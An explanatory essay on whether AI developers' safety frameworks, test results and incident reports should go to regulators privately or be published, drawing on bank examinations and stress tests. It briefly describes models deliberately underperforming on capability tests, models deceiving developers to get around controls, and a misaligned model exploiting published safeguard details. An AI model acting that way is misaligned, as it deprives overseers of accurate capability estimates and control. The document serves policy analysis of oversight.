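# Confidential regulator access versus public disclosure of AI safety frameworks

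## What AI developers report, to whom, and how a report can mislead

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as giving serious help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states have required developers to report part of what they find. Lawmakers can choose whether those reports go to a regulator or to the public. Under confidential supervision, a regulator receives or inspects information that the law keeps from the public, as bank examiners do. Public disclosure rules require firms to publish specified information, as factories must with their toxic emissions. The choice may affect what a developer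 puts in its report, and even how hard its staff look for bad results.

The developer designs the tests, runs them and sees the results first. It also stands to lose from bad results, which can delay a release, require expensive safeguards or drive customers away. In a June 2024 open letter, which the California Assembly quoted in its analysis of an earlier AI bill, current and former OpenAI employees argued that companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only "weak obligations" to share what they know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Verification is any check on a self-report that does not depend on the word of the firm that made it.

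Developers do sometimes report alarming results without much prompting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed a large jump in its Mythos model's cyber capability before releasing the model. Such candour may help a developer commercially, because a high score can attract buyers who want to find flaws in their own software. It can also hurt the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, and that on June 12 the US government blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a sister model, Fable. Whatever the exact reasons for that order, a rival would have considered it when deciding how to describe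 its own results.

### Four kinds of report

Developers can report four different things, and a good reason for keeping one of them secret may be a poor reason for another.

The most general document is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at each level of danger. California law calls it a "frontier AI framework". It sets capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A framework mostly covers future conduct and contains few facts about any particular model, so publishing it reveals little confidential information, and readers can later hold the company to what it wrote. A vague framework can still mislead. If it specifies neither a test nor a score for a threshold, nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed it.

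Capability findings describe which tests the staff ran on a single model, under what conditions, and how the model scored against the thresholds. Developers usually publish a version of these findings in a system card (or model card), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Once the model is on sale, outside researchers can repeat some of the tests, but they normally have to use the version that customers get. That version refuses many dangerous requests, so they may see less of the model's underlying ability than the developer's staff can.

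Outsiders have even less evidence about models that a company uses internally. Developers now use their own models to write code, generate training data and carry out AI research, sometimes well before release. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. They want developers to report, among other things, how long these models typically run unsteered and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A researcher cannot establish either fact by buying access to a product, so the developer's risk assessment may be outsiders' only evidence about internal use.

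The remaining kind of report concerns incidents that have already happened. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that hides an incident with victims runs a real risk of being found out, because such incidents tend to leave traces in police files and the press, whereas a deception that staff notice and stop on the company's own servers leaves no such trace.

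Lawmakers can make each of these reports public or confidential independently of the others, which gives sixteen combinations, not counting differences in detail. Most real regimes are mixtures. SB 53 makes frameworks and summaries of model findings public but keeps internal-use assessments and incident reports confidential. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary rulebook for complying with the European Union's AI Act, divides the material by level of detail instead. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full framework and model report, and publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could also stagger disclosure over time, first telling regulators and auditors how an internal model is related to the developer's public models, then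 telling everyone else after a short delay.

Developers first published frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, according to CSIS, 20 leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing such a framework. Legal requirements followed. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Illinois enacted a law modelled on the two state laws in July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier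 AI Laws* (2026). The California Legislature justified its requirement in the text of SB 53 by noting that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". CSIS observes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, while the heavier ones failed. Much of what the law now requires is therefore a document whose form the companies developed.

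### What each recipient can do with a report

Regulators can act on the reports they receive. The European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order its recall since August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. How well these powers work depends on whether officials can understand a technical report and are willing to challenge it. If the report is confidential, the public has little way to judge either.

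Independent evaluators usually can't order a developer to do anything, but they can rerun tests, read the records of what the model did and ask why staff chose one method over another. How much they discover depends on their access. They get the most in an embedded assessment, which gives them employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Whether anyone else learns of their findings depends on what the developer has agreed to let them publish.

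Other firms may act on what they read in a report. A business customer may cancel a contract. A competitor may copy a technique or, if the report describes a new model, learn that a rival has started a major training run. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company reveals it has shifted much of its computing power to internal research, others may feel compelled to speed up their own. But a firm that publishes good safety practices also puts pressure on its competitors to match them.

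Publication reaches all of these readers at once, along with journalists, academics, voters and people who mean harm. Academics can compare a company's claims with how the product behaves. Attackers can study a description of the safeguards for ways around them, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could use the same information. They propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. This seems right for the workings of a safeguard but less so for test results, because a summary often leaves out the details a sceptic would need to judge whether the test was any good.

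### How a true number can understate a capability

A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out its best performance. Testers can give the model more computing time per question, better instructions, software tools or several attempts. They can also train it further on similar tasks or use a version without the safety training that makes it refuse.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework sets a threshold of 60% on a test of 100 hacking tasks. The staff give the model a short prompt, no special tools and one attempt at each task, and it solves 40. The developer accurately reports in its system card that the model scored 40%, below the threshold. If the staff had spent a month on the same test with tools, extra training and a version of the model that does not refuse, it would have solved 70, and the framework would have required stronger safeguards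 before release.

A careful reader of the system card would probably not notice anything wrong. The statistical margin of error on 40 out of 100 is about 10 points either way, so even a pessimistic reading stays under 60%. That margin accounts for chance in which tasks the testers picked and how the model performed on the day, but not for effort the testers never made.

Allowing a second attempt at each task can also change the result, without a month of extra work. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Given two tries, it fails both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it solves 64% of the tasks and crosses the threshold. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the gain smaller. A model that always solves the same forty tasks and never the other sixty gains nothing from a second try. A score is hard to interpret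 unless the report also includes the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

Samwald and colleagues tried to close this gap through the EU code. Signatories must elicit their models' capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and must describe in the model report how they did it. Testers should also have engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that might produce "artificially lowered capability estimates", and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These requirements are sensible, though people can still disagree about what attacker to assume. Developers' public accounts of their methods contain some of the needed detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers against the code's standard and records details such as flexible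 computing limits in cyber tests and scores that allow five attempts in weapons-related tests.

Developer sandbagging is when a company understates its model's dangerous capabilities. It can do this through weak elicitation, making little effort to draw out what the model can do. It can also test selectively, by testing an early version or by running five tests and reporting only the three with reassuring results. Or it can slant the report, for example by putting a worrying result in an appendix and calling the test conditions unrealistic. A rushed test and a deliberately weak one can produce the same system card, so telling them apart takes internal evidence, such as unreported test runs or messages about why the staff stopped testing when they did.

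Model sandbagging is a separate problem, in which the model itself deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Researchers have induced this in experiments. It could lead an honest company to publish a number that is too low. The remedy is better testing, whether the report is public or confidential. The two problems can still compound each other, because a company that wants to report low risk has little reason to look hard for sandbagging that might raise its estimate.

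### Two questions to ask of any reporting system

Two questions help in judging a firm's report, whether it covers a bank's loans, a factory's emissions or an AI model: does the firm gain by telling the truth, and who could catch a false report? Let C be what the truth would cost the firm, p the chance that someone exposes an understatement, and L the loss on exposure. A firm that cares only about money will understate when C is greater than p × L. If reporting the 70% score would cost the invented developer $200 million in delay and safeguards, and exposure would cost it $1 billion, it gains by understating whenever the chance of exposure is below one in five.

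Publication increases C, because it may scare off customers and competitors may copy what it reveals. It also tends to increase p, since more people can compare the report with what they know, and L, since the embarrassment is public. Confidentiality lowers C, but only by the part that comes from readers other than the regulator. If the regulator would require the same $200 million of delay and safeguards, confidentiality doesn't make the true score any cheaper to report. When the report is confidential, p depends on the regulator's own inspectors and on employees willing to talk.

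The arithmetic also holds only if the developer knows the true figure. A developer that stops testing after measuring 40% has no higher figure to conceal, and if the law punishes false statements but tolerates weak tests, stopping there may be the safest legal choice. An outsider cannot find the missing 30 points from the document alone, because nobody measured them. Someone has to test the model again with more effort.

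## Bank examinations: the case for keeping reports secret

American bank supervisors send examiners to read a bank's records and then keep their conclusions secret. The supervisors still depend partly on what the bank's managers tell them, because managers usually know about a weakness first, just as an AI developer's staff usually know first about a weakness in its model. Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argued in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) that publishing the conclusions would make the information harder to collect.

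### How an examination works

Three federal agencies examine most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of most state-chartered banks. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. An examiner who doubts that a borrower will repay can ask for the loan file and compare it with the value the bank has put on the loan.

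*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) describes three ways supervisors gather information about banks. Examiners visit every bank, normally once a year. Between visits, supervisors analyse data remotely, and they keep year-round offices in the headquarters of the largest banks. Examiners visit some smaller banks only every 18 months. Up to 188 more community banks may qualify for that interval under a housing law passed in 2026, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026).

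The examiners then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components, known by their initials as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (how easily the bank can raise cash) and sensitivity to market swings. They also give an overall rating on the same scale and detailed written comments. Even if the ratings are never made public, banks with a 3 or worse get closer scrutiny, and supervisors may make a bank with a 4 or 5 raise new capital or tighten its lending.

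The Freedom of Information Act exempts bank examination reports from release, and a bank may not publish its own report without its supervisor's permission. Lawyers call this material "confidential supervisory information". The OCC's current rule suggests that someone who discloses it without permission could face criminal penalties. Depositors and investors can still read the bank's quarterly financial reports, formal enforcement orders and, for the largest banks, the results of stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession.

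In a proposed rule of August 2026, the OCC (2026) justified this secrecy by saying that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away customers, investors and business partners, and might lead to a bank run, in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. It could also make banks "apprehensive about openly sharing information" and discourage examiners from criticising them. Even accurate information might cause a run, while a loss of candour could keep the supervisor from getting accurate information at all. Prescott worked out this second argument in detail.

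### Why publication could make a weak bank less honest

There is a good economic case for publishing bank examination reports. Examinations are expensive, and investors would like to know the results. Any number of investors can use the same report, so keeping it secret forces outsiders to duplicate the supervisor's work or do without.

Prescott objects that the case for publication assumes the supervisor already has the information. A bank that admits a weakness to its supervisor faces extra scrutiny, restrictions or a demand for capital. If the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank also faces a market reaction, such as higher borrowing costs or departing customers. That reaction hurts only weak banks, so publication discourages honesty at the banks the supervisor most needs to hear from. Prescott and Slivinski compare the supervisor to a television detective who won't name an informant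 because the tips would stop.

In an invented example, a weak bank can admit a problem or conceal it. Admitting it costs the bank $2 million in supervisory demands, plus $5 million in the market if the supervisor publishes the result. Examiners detect a concealed problem with probability 0.3 and fine the bank $10 million, so concealment has an expected cost of 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million.

| | Cost of admitting | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
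|---|---|---|---|
| Secret result | 2 | 3 | Admit |
| Published result | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 | Conceal |

A supervisor that publishes its reports ends up with less information to publish, because banks conceal their problems. To make banks honest again, it would have to raise the expected fine for concealment above 7. If the fine stayed at 10, examiners would need to catch more than 70% of concealed problems instead of 30%. If they could catch no more than 30%, the fine would have to exceed 23.3.

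Secrecy changes the bank's choice only when the expected penalty lies between the two costs of admission, here between 2 and 7. If supervisory demands alone cost the bank 4, it would conceal the problem under either arrangement, since 4 is more than the expected penalty of 3. If the market reaction cost only 0.5, the bank would admit the problem under either one. Publication can also raise the chance of detection and the loss on exposure, which the example leaves out. If analysts reading the published results raised the chance of detection to 0.5, and angry investors raised the loss to 15, the expected penalty would rise to 7.5 and the bank would admit the problem even if results were published. The theory can't show which numbers are realistic.

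Some evidence suggests that the market would react. Mehran and Spatt, two financial economists who favour publication, cite a 1998 study by Berger and colleagues which found that examination ratings affect the prices of banks' securities. The finding supports both sides, since it means that ratings contain information investors would find useful and that a weak bank has reason to fear their release.

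### Why voluntary publication doesn't stay voluntary

One possible compromise is to let each bank decide whether to publish its rating. Prescott argues that this would have almost the same effect as compulsory publication, through a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose five banks have ratings from 1 to 5, and fully informed investors would value them at 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. While every rating is secret, investors can't tell the banks apart and value each at the average, 80. The best bank publishes its rating and rises to 100. The other four now average 75, so the bank worth 90 publishes too. The remaining three average 70, so the bank worth 80 publishes. The last two average 65, so the bank worth 70 publishes. Investors then know that the last bank is worth 60, even though it hasn't published its rating.

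If banks could disclose their ratings, investors would assume that a bank that stayed silent had a poor one, because they know that every bank has an examiner's report and that a bank can't forge it. Prescott and Slivinski conclude that a supervisor who wants to keep ratings secret "better stop all the banks from disclosing", which is what the law does. Banning strong banks from advertising their good ratings protects weak banks' willingness to talk to their examiners.

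Unravelling is much weaker when firms choose their own tests. An AI developer that publishes nothing about a certain danger may have found a bad result or may never have tested for it, and readers can't tell which.

### Speaking to two audiences at once

Prescott's weak bank has two audiences, the supervisor and the market, and the market's presence makes it less honest with the supervisor. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can also make a speaker more honest with the first.

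In their model, a speaker knows which of two states the world is in and makes a claim about it to two listeners. The claim is "cheap talk", meaning that the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can verify it. Each listener then chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true state. The model assigns a number, for each listener in each state, to what the speaker gains when that listener acts on the truth instead of the opposite. If the number is negative, the speaker would like to mislead that listener. In private, a listener can believe the speaker only if the speaker gains from honesty in both states. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, so the speaker adds up the two gains and can be honest if the sum is not negative in either state.

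One of their examples is a firm that deals with a credit-rating agency and a trade union. It wants the agency to think it prosperous, to get a good rating, and the union to think it poor, to keep wage demands down. Neither can believe what the firm tells it in private. These invented payoffs show what happens when the firm has to tell both the same thing:

| True state | Gain from honesty with the agency | Gain from honesty with the union | Sum in public |
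|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Struggling | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Both sums are positive, so the firm tells the truth in public even though it would have lied to each audience separately. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In one-sided discipline, the speaker would be honest with one listener anyway, and that relationship matters enough to keep its public statements honest for the other. Their example is a firm that would always exaggerate to a potential competitor to scare it off, but needs investors to believe it. The competitor can learn something from the firm's public statements if investors matter more to the firm, but if the competitor matters more, even investors can no longer trust those statements.

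Prescott's case is an example of that last outcome, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their model leaves out penalties, but the payoffs here include the expected fine. With the numbers from the earlier example, a weak bank gains 3 − 2 = 1 by being honest with its supervisor, but loses 5 when investors hear the truth. The total is −4, so the bank lies in public, although it would have been honest in private.

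In the two-state model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener privately is also honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this need not hold with three possible types of speaker, because publication can then destroy honest communication with both audiences. Real firms have far more than two possible conditions, so the two-state result is less reassuring than it looks.

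Under the model, whether publishing an AI developer's test scores makes them more believable may depend on the capability tested. Buyers of security software may reward a high score on cyber tests, while a regulator may respond to it with costly demands. The developer then has reasons both to overstate and to understate the score, so a public score could be more believable than one given to either audience alone. Few legitimate buyers want help making a pathogen, so the developer has little reason to resist the temptation to report a low score.

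### Banks also understate risk in confidence

Secrecy protects banks from market penalties for what they report, but not from supervisory penalties, which can be large. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, their owners' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. Under the international Basel rules, many large banks have used their own models to estimate the risk of their loans and trades, and these estimates have helped determine how much capital they need. A bank that reports less risk can hold less capital. Three groups of economists tested whether banks understated their risk to take advantage of this.

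*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines "value at risk", the loss that a bank expects its trading desk to exceed only rarely. At the usual 99% standard, losses should exceed the reported figure on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. More frequent breaches suggest that the figure was too low. The paper found that banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their equity capital fell. Banks understated their risk most often when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate reports. The study is a poor test of secrecy in particular, because large banks also publish value-at-risk figures.

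*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) measures bias by comparing the default probabilities that banks assign to the same company when they lend to it jointly. A bank that consistently gives lower figures than its partners is probably understating the risk. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and the difference across a whole loan portfolio was as much as one percentage point. That is a large gap, because a typical corporate borrower has only a few percent chance of defaulting in a year.

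German banks switched loans to their own models in stages. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig used this to compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old fixed ones. The banks systematically underestimated default rates for the model-based loans. In a 2016 working-paper version, the economists reported that actual default rates exceeded the estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk they were leaving out of their reports. If they had made an honest modelling error, they would probably have charged low interest too.

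None of the three studies compared a secret system with a public one, so they don't show whether publication would have made the reports better or worse. They do show that secrecy was not enough to ensure honest reports. In the terms of the worked example, the supervisory cost of honesty was often greater than the expected penalty for understating, and secrecy doesn't change that because it removes only the market's reaction.

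The economists caught the banks by comparing several firms' estimates of the same borrower and by waiting to see which loans failed. Supervisors can do both with confidential data. Their strictness also matters. A 2018 study by Costello and colleagues, cited by Mehran and Spatt, found that stricter regulators were more likely to get banks to correct their quarterly financial reports.

Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, had also stressed the need for checks. The paper models a regulator that must decide which banks to audit, and concludes that it should audit banks that report low risk more intensively than banks that report high risk. Banks that report low risk are allowed to hold less capital, so a risky bank has a reason to fake that report. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator with few inspectors should look hardest at developers that report weak capabilities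 and use those reports to justify the lightest safeguards.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the case for publication

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that supervisors had known of problems at the bank as early as December 2021 and had warned its managers several times during 2022. Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt point out in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* that the market learned how serious the problems were only days before the collapse. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, said in July 2026 that "dozens of outstanding supervisory matters" were open when the bank failed.

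SVB's supervisors had a good deal of information, which secrecy may have helped them get, but they failed to make the bank act on it. Prescott's model is about what the bank tells the supervisor and barely addresses a supervisor who hears bad news and does too little. Prescott and Slivinski accept in a note that publication might force a supervisor to act sooner, and they suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails.

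In a second article, *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Mehran and Spatt explain why supervisors tend to be slow to act. Supervisors told them that examiners fear being wrong and may delay a downgrade for several quarters even when a bank is clearly in poor condition. Managers may contest a bad rating, and senior officials may not back the examiner. At large banks, a supervisor may repeatedly warn that a downgrade is coming instead of making it. Politics may also matter. Mehran and Spatt cite a 2019 study by Lambert, which found that regulators were nearly 44% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Outsiders can't object to these delays because they don't know about them.

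They would therefore publish some of the ratings. Investors could then demand changes while a bank was still healthy enough to make them, and a stronger bank could buy a weak one before its losses grew. They also object that secrecy is unfair to investors, since a bank may sell shares while its supervisors know it is in worse condition than buyers think. They give Deutsche Bank as an example of useful publicity. Its share price fell 3% in July 2014 when the press reported American regulators' criticisms. The bank raised $11.5 billion in new equity around that time, which two senior employees credited to a whistleblower's attempt to alert investors. One bank's experience isn't much evidence, and the bank may have needed the money anyway.

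Mehran and Spatt's answer to Prescott is to publish and also raise the penalties for lying. In the worked example, a fine above 23.3 restores honesty. But a fine deters only a bank that expects to be caught, and Mehran and Spatt themselves describe the people who would have to catch it as timid and slow. If the chance of detection were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the fine would have to exceed 70, which a failing bank might be unable to pay.

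Mehran and Spatt are more persuasive on bank runs. Two leaks, one about supervisors' concerns at several regional banks in 2023 and one about OCC ratings in 2024, caused no runs. The second revealed that 11 of 22 large banks had a rating of 3 for operational risk and governance. These were mild tests, though. Depositors can't tell from a count of mediocre ratings whether their own bank is about to fail, and Mehran and Spatt had not checked whether the earlier leak hurt the share prices of the banks concerned.

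Mehran and Spatt concede that full disclosure of the supervisors' assessments of SVB most likely would not have helped, because the assessments were inadequate. They cite Guynn's estimate that the bank was effectively insolvent by late September 2022, with its bonds valued at market prices. They find it puzzling that supervisors did not conclude this from the bank's quarterly reports. Those reports were public, so investors and depositors had missed it too. A reader of an AI system card might likewise have the relevant figures and not see what they imply.

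Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, gives another reason for caution about the case. Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, and supervision has such a general purpose that almost any bank failure can be blamed at least partly on it. Outsiders also cannot count the banks that secret supervision rescued, because a successful private warning normally stays private. The public record therefore makes confidential supervision look worse than it is, by an amount nobody outside the agencies can measure.

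In *Should More Supervisory Information Be Publicly Disclosed?* (2003), Thomas Hoenig asked how supervisors could give investors better information. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he later suggested, as vice chairman of the FDIC, that regulators consider making large banks disclose material examination findings, such as weak control systems, with management's explanations. This proposal is narrower than publishing every rating and would keep most examiners' comments private. But the market would still penalize banks for the findings they have most reason to hide, so Prescott's objection still applies.

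### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the agencies have narrowed the focus of bank examinations and proposed to loosen the secrecy of examination findings. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its supervisory operating principles for the first time, directing staff to focus on material financial risks. The OCC and FDIC adopted similar standards in August 2026, which also limit how far back examiners can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). On December 4 the agencies' joint council, the FFIEC, finished the first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS rating system in 30 years (FFIEC, 2026). The revision keeps the six components but gives more weight to factors that materially affect a bank's finances. Each agency still has to adopt the change, and OCC examiners will use the old version until the OCC adopts the new one (Newsroom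 America, 2026, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*).

The agencies also tightened security. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in July that examiners will send and store less of the most sensitive material and may read it at the bank instead. In a joint announcement with the other two agencies, the FDIC promised to tell banks of a material data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents this. These precautions matter for candour because a bank that fears a leak has the same reason to withhold information as one that expects publication.

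Pressure to relax the confidentiality rules came largely from people who wanted to let banks share more with business partners. According to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*, Bowman argued in January 2026 that broad secrecy rules could obstruct cooperation that makes banks safer. Senator Bill Hagerty urged all the agencies to let banks share the confidential material under confidentiality agreements. The FDIC proposed new rules at the end of June, and the OCC followed on August 3. The Federal Reserve had not done so by mid-August.

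Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) compares the two agencies' proposals. Both would let a bank share examination material with affiliated companies, service providers, candidates for senior posts and possible merger partners without case-by-case approval, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would cap the merger partners at two per transaction, and the FDIC at three over five years. The OCC would also let trade associations collect material for a limited time, to combine it anonymously or to lobby for their members. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* notes that only the OCC would remove the references to criminal prosecution for unauthorised disclosure.

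Neither proposal would make current ratings public, but both would allow the release of material after 25 years, when an old rating can do a bank little harm. Historians could then judge how well supervisors did their work, though far too late for anyone to correct mistakes. The OCC acknowledges in its proposal that the current rules hinder accountability by limiting what the public can learn about how it supervises banks.

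The exception for merger partners could start a small version of the unravelling that Prescott described. At present, a bank seeking a buyer can truthfully say that it needs the supervisor's approval to show its rating. Once the bank is free to show it, a buyer can ask to see the rating and will take a refusal as a bad sign. A weak bank hoping to be rescued by a merger would then have a new reason to hide its problems from the examiner.

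## Bank stress tests: published results from private data and models

The Federal Reserve publishes each large bank's stress test results every June, unlike the findings of its confidential examinations. It keeps private the detailed data that banks submit and, until October 2025, it also kept private much of the model that uses those data to project losses.

The main American stress tests have produced public results for individual banks since 2009, although the Fed disclosed less detail in the 2011 test (Philadelphia Fed, 2014). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to publish at least a summary.

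### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve's stress test starts with a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The banks supply data on their loans, securities and trading positions. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the 21 models that combine the scenario with these data. Some models estimate losses on a particular kind of loan, while others estimate trading losses or revenue. Together they project each bank's capital over nine quarters, on the assumption that the bank keeps lending as much as before.

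In an invented example, a bank has $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets counted in proportion to their riskiness), so its capital ratio is 12%. The models project these losses:

| | Amount | Loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $200bn | 3% | $6bn |
| Commercial property loans | $100bn | 9% | $9bn |
| Credit card loans | $50bn | 16% | $8bn |
| Trading positions | | | $7bn |
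| Total | | | $30bn |

The bank also earns $12 billion during the nine quarters. Ignoring tax, its capital falls by $18 billion to $42 billion, or 8.4% of risk-weighted assets. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, here $3 billion or 0.6 percentage points, to this fall of 3.6 points. The sum, 4.2%, is the bank's "stress capital buffer". The bank must hold this buffer on top of a 4.5% minimum, so it needs 8.7%. The largest banks also face a capital surcharge. A bank that uses part of its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

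If the Fed's model put the loss rate on commercial property at 5% instead of 9%, the buffer would fall to 3.4% and the bank would need $4 billion less capital. Because a single figure in the model can change a bank's required capital by billions of dollars, banks care a lot about who chooses it and whether they can see it.

### Why the government published the 2009 results

In early 2009 investors couldn't tell which large American banks would survive their mortgage losses, and many banks couldn't give them a credible answer. Investors assumed the worst and sold bank shares, which made it harder for the banks to raise capital. The Treasury and the bank regulators tested 19 of the largest institutions and published the scenario, the basic method and each institution's result. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75 billion in total.

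Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that nine of the ten banks raised private money within the six months the government allowed. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis.

Publishing the results probably helped, but it was only part of the rescue. The government had also promised capital to banks that couldn't raise it elsewhere and was guaranteeing much of their borrowing. An investor who read that a bank was $10 billion short of capital therefore knew that the Treasury could provide it. Without that promise, the same news might have caused a run.

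Prescott and Slivinski, who argued for keeping routine examinations secret, supported publishing the results of the 2009 stress test. A routine examination protects taxpayers, who stand behind insured deposits, and it can do that even when only the supervisor sees the findings. The government ran the 2009 test to reassure investors and creditors, so they had to see the results. Prescott and Slivinski added that the results would have come out even if publication had been left to the banks, through unravelling, in which banks with good results publish them and the rest follow because investors treat silence as a bad sign.

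This explains why publication was useful, but it doesn't remove Prescott's worry that publication makes weak banks less candid. The later American tests reduce the problem because they rely less on what managers volunteer. An examiner may depend on a manager to mention a doubt about a borrower, but for a stress test, a bank mostly fills in standard forms about its loans and trades, and the Fed decides what the figures imply. To mislead the Fed, a bank would often have to falsify records that examiners can check, which is riskier than keeping quiet about a doubt.

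Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, show that publishing results can also stop banks from sharing risk with each other, much as nobody could buy fire insurance if everyone knew whose house would burn down. But they also find that banks sometimes don't trust one another enough to share risk without some disclosure.

Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* describes a model by Pierre Chaigneau and two colleagues in which a regulator does best to withhold individual results in good times, when creditors assume that most banks are sound, and to publish them in a crisis, when creditors suspect every bank. But creditors would take publication as a sign that the regulator was alarmed, so the regulator would be tempted to delay it. The Fed avoids this problem by publishing every June regardless of the state of the economy, although this sometimes exposes a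 weak bank in calm times.

### Tests that European banks run on themselves

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the European Union's stress tests, also publishes detailed results for each bank. But European banks use their own models, following a common method, to project their losses over three years under the EBA's scenario, so the published results are partly self-reported. Supervisors compare these projections with those from their own model and may press a bank to change its figures.

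Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, investigated whether banks had adjusted their models to get better results in 2016 than their 2014 models would have given. The two Fed economists couldn't see the models, but the EBA had published each bank's projected loss rates by country and type of loan, along with the growth, inflation and unemployment figures in the scenarios. They used these to estimate how each bank's projected losses depended on economic conditions in 2014 and in 2016. They then calculated what the 2014 models would have projected for the same loans in the 2016 scenario.

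The banks that stood to lose most from the change in scenario changed their models in ways that reduced their projected losses most. Niepmann and Stebunovs reported in *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018) that total projected credit losses would have been about 28% higher if the banks had kept their 2014 models. For the ten banks that gained most, the model changes reduced projected losses by an average of 15% of core capital.

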